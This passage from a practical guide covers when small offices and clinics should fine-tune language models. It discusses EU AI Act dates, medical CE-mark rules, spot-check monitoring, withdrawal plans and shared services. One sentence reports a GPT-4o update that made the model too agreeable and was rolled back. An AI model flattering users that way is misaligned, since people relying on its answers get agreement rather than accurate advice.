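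| Document a general-purpose model and its training | Almost never, for a small fine-tune | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | A chat box for patients, clients or pupils | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for listed high-risk uses | Emergency triage, grading pupils or deciding on public benefits | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk products | Some AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

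In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, and those for products to August 2028. It also proposed softening the duty to ensure staff understand AI. An institution should therefore check which dates are in force before relying on the original timetable.

Fine-tuning a model very rarely makes a small office responsible for the whole model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it with three passes through 5,000 letters of 800 tokens each would use 12 million tokens, less than a millionth as many.

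How the office uses the model matters much more. A tool that drafts routine letters for a doctor to check probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one used to decide which emergency patient to treat first would. For a high-risk system, the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it.

Medical software has separate rules. Renner and colleagues explain that an AI system with a medical purpose needs a CE mark, showing that it meets EU product rules, before a health institution uses it routinely. An institution may use a device it built itself without a CE mark, but only under strict conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The institution then has a provider's responsibilities as well as a deployer's. A clinic that wants a model to suggest diagnoses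 should take legal advice before starting any training.

### Review and withdrawal

Once the model is in use, a clinician could read 20 randomly chosen answers a month. If 5% of answers contain a serious fault, the clinician has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within three months.

The office should also keep a one-page record of the base model and adapter, their hashes, the training data and the test results. It should repeat the full test whenever it changes the base model, the adapter or the compression method. If it only changes the instructions or updates the server software, repeating the refusal, honesty and task tests is probably enough.

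The withdrawal plan should list every copy of the adapter, including backups, copies on laptops and any model it has been merged into. It should also say how staff will work without the tool, because people will be reluctant to switch it off if they have forgotten how to write letters themselves.

An office can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company could undo an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable, because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Similarly, a clinic that has emailed its adapter to a partner cannot recall the partner's copy.

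### Whether to do it alone, share a service or refrain

Local fine-tuning keeps the records in the building and lets people who know the local abbreviations prepare the data. Some projects needed only one graphics card and fewer than 100 reports, but they had researchers working on them. Amateurs can now use training software, but a proper leakage test still takes expertise, a need that led the French regulator to build PANAME.

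A regional hospital or professional association could provide that expertise by preparing one model for 100 practices and auditing it thoroughly. If each practice ran the 19-hour test itself, the total would be 1,900 hours. Practices already pool records for other purposes. For example, the notes in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues came from a research collection built on a national registry for family doctors.

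That study also shows the danger of pooling records, since a model trained on everyone's notes could reveal one practice's patients to staff at all the others. A central archive is also a more attractive target for attackers than 100 small ones. The practices would have to agree in advance on who is responsible for the data, to avoid a dispute like the one over Foresight. They could train a shared adapter without pooling their records, which avoids the central archive, but this is harder to set up and the adapter can still memorize patient details.

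A better service would share a model trained on public or invented letters, along with the test prompts and a specialist's time. Each practice would still have to test the model on its own cases, but it wouldn't have to check the weights for patient data, because they would contain none.

For now, most small offices that want help with letters are better off using an untuned model than training one on real records. Fine-tuning without specialist help is easier to justify for a narrow task, such as sorting a legal-aid office's enquiries into housing, debt and family law. The office can remove names before training, and a caseworker who reads an enquiry will notice if the model has put it in the wrong category.
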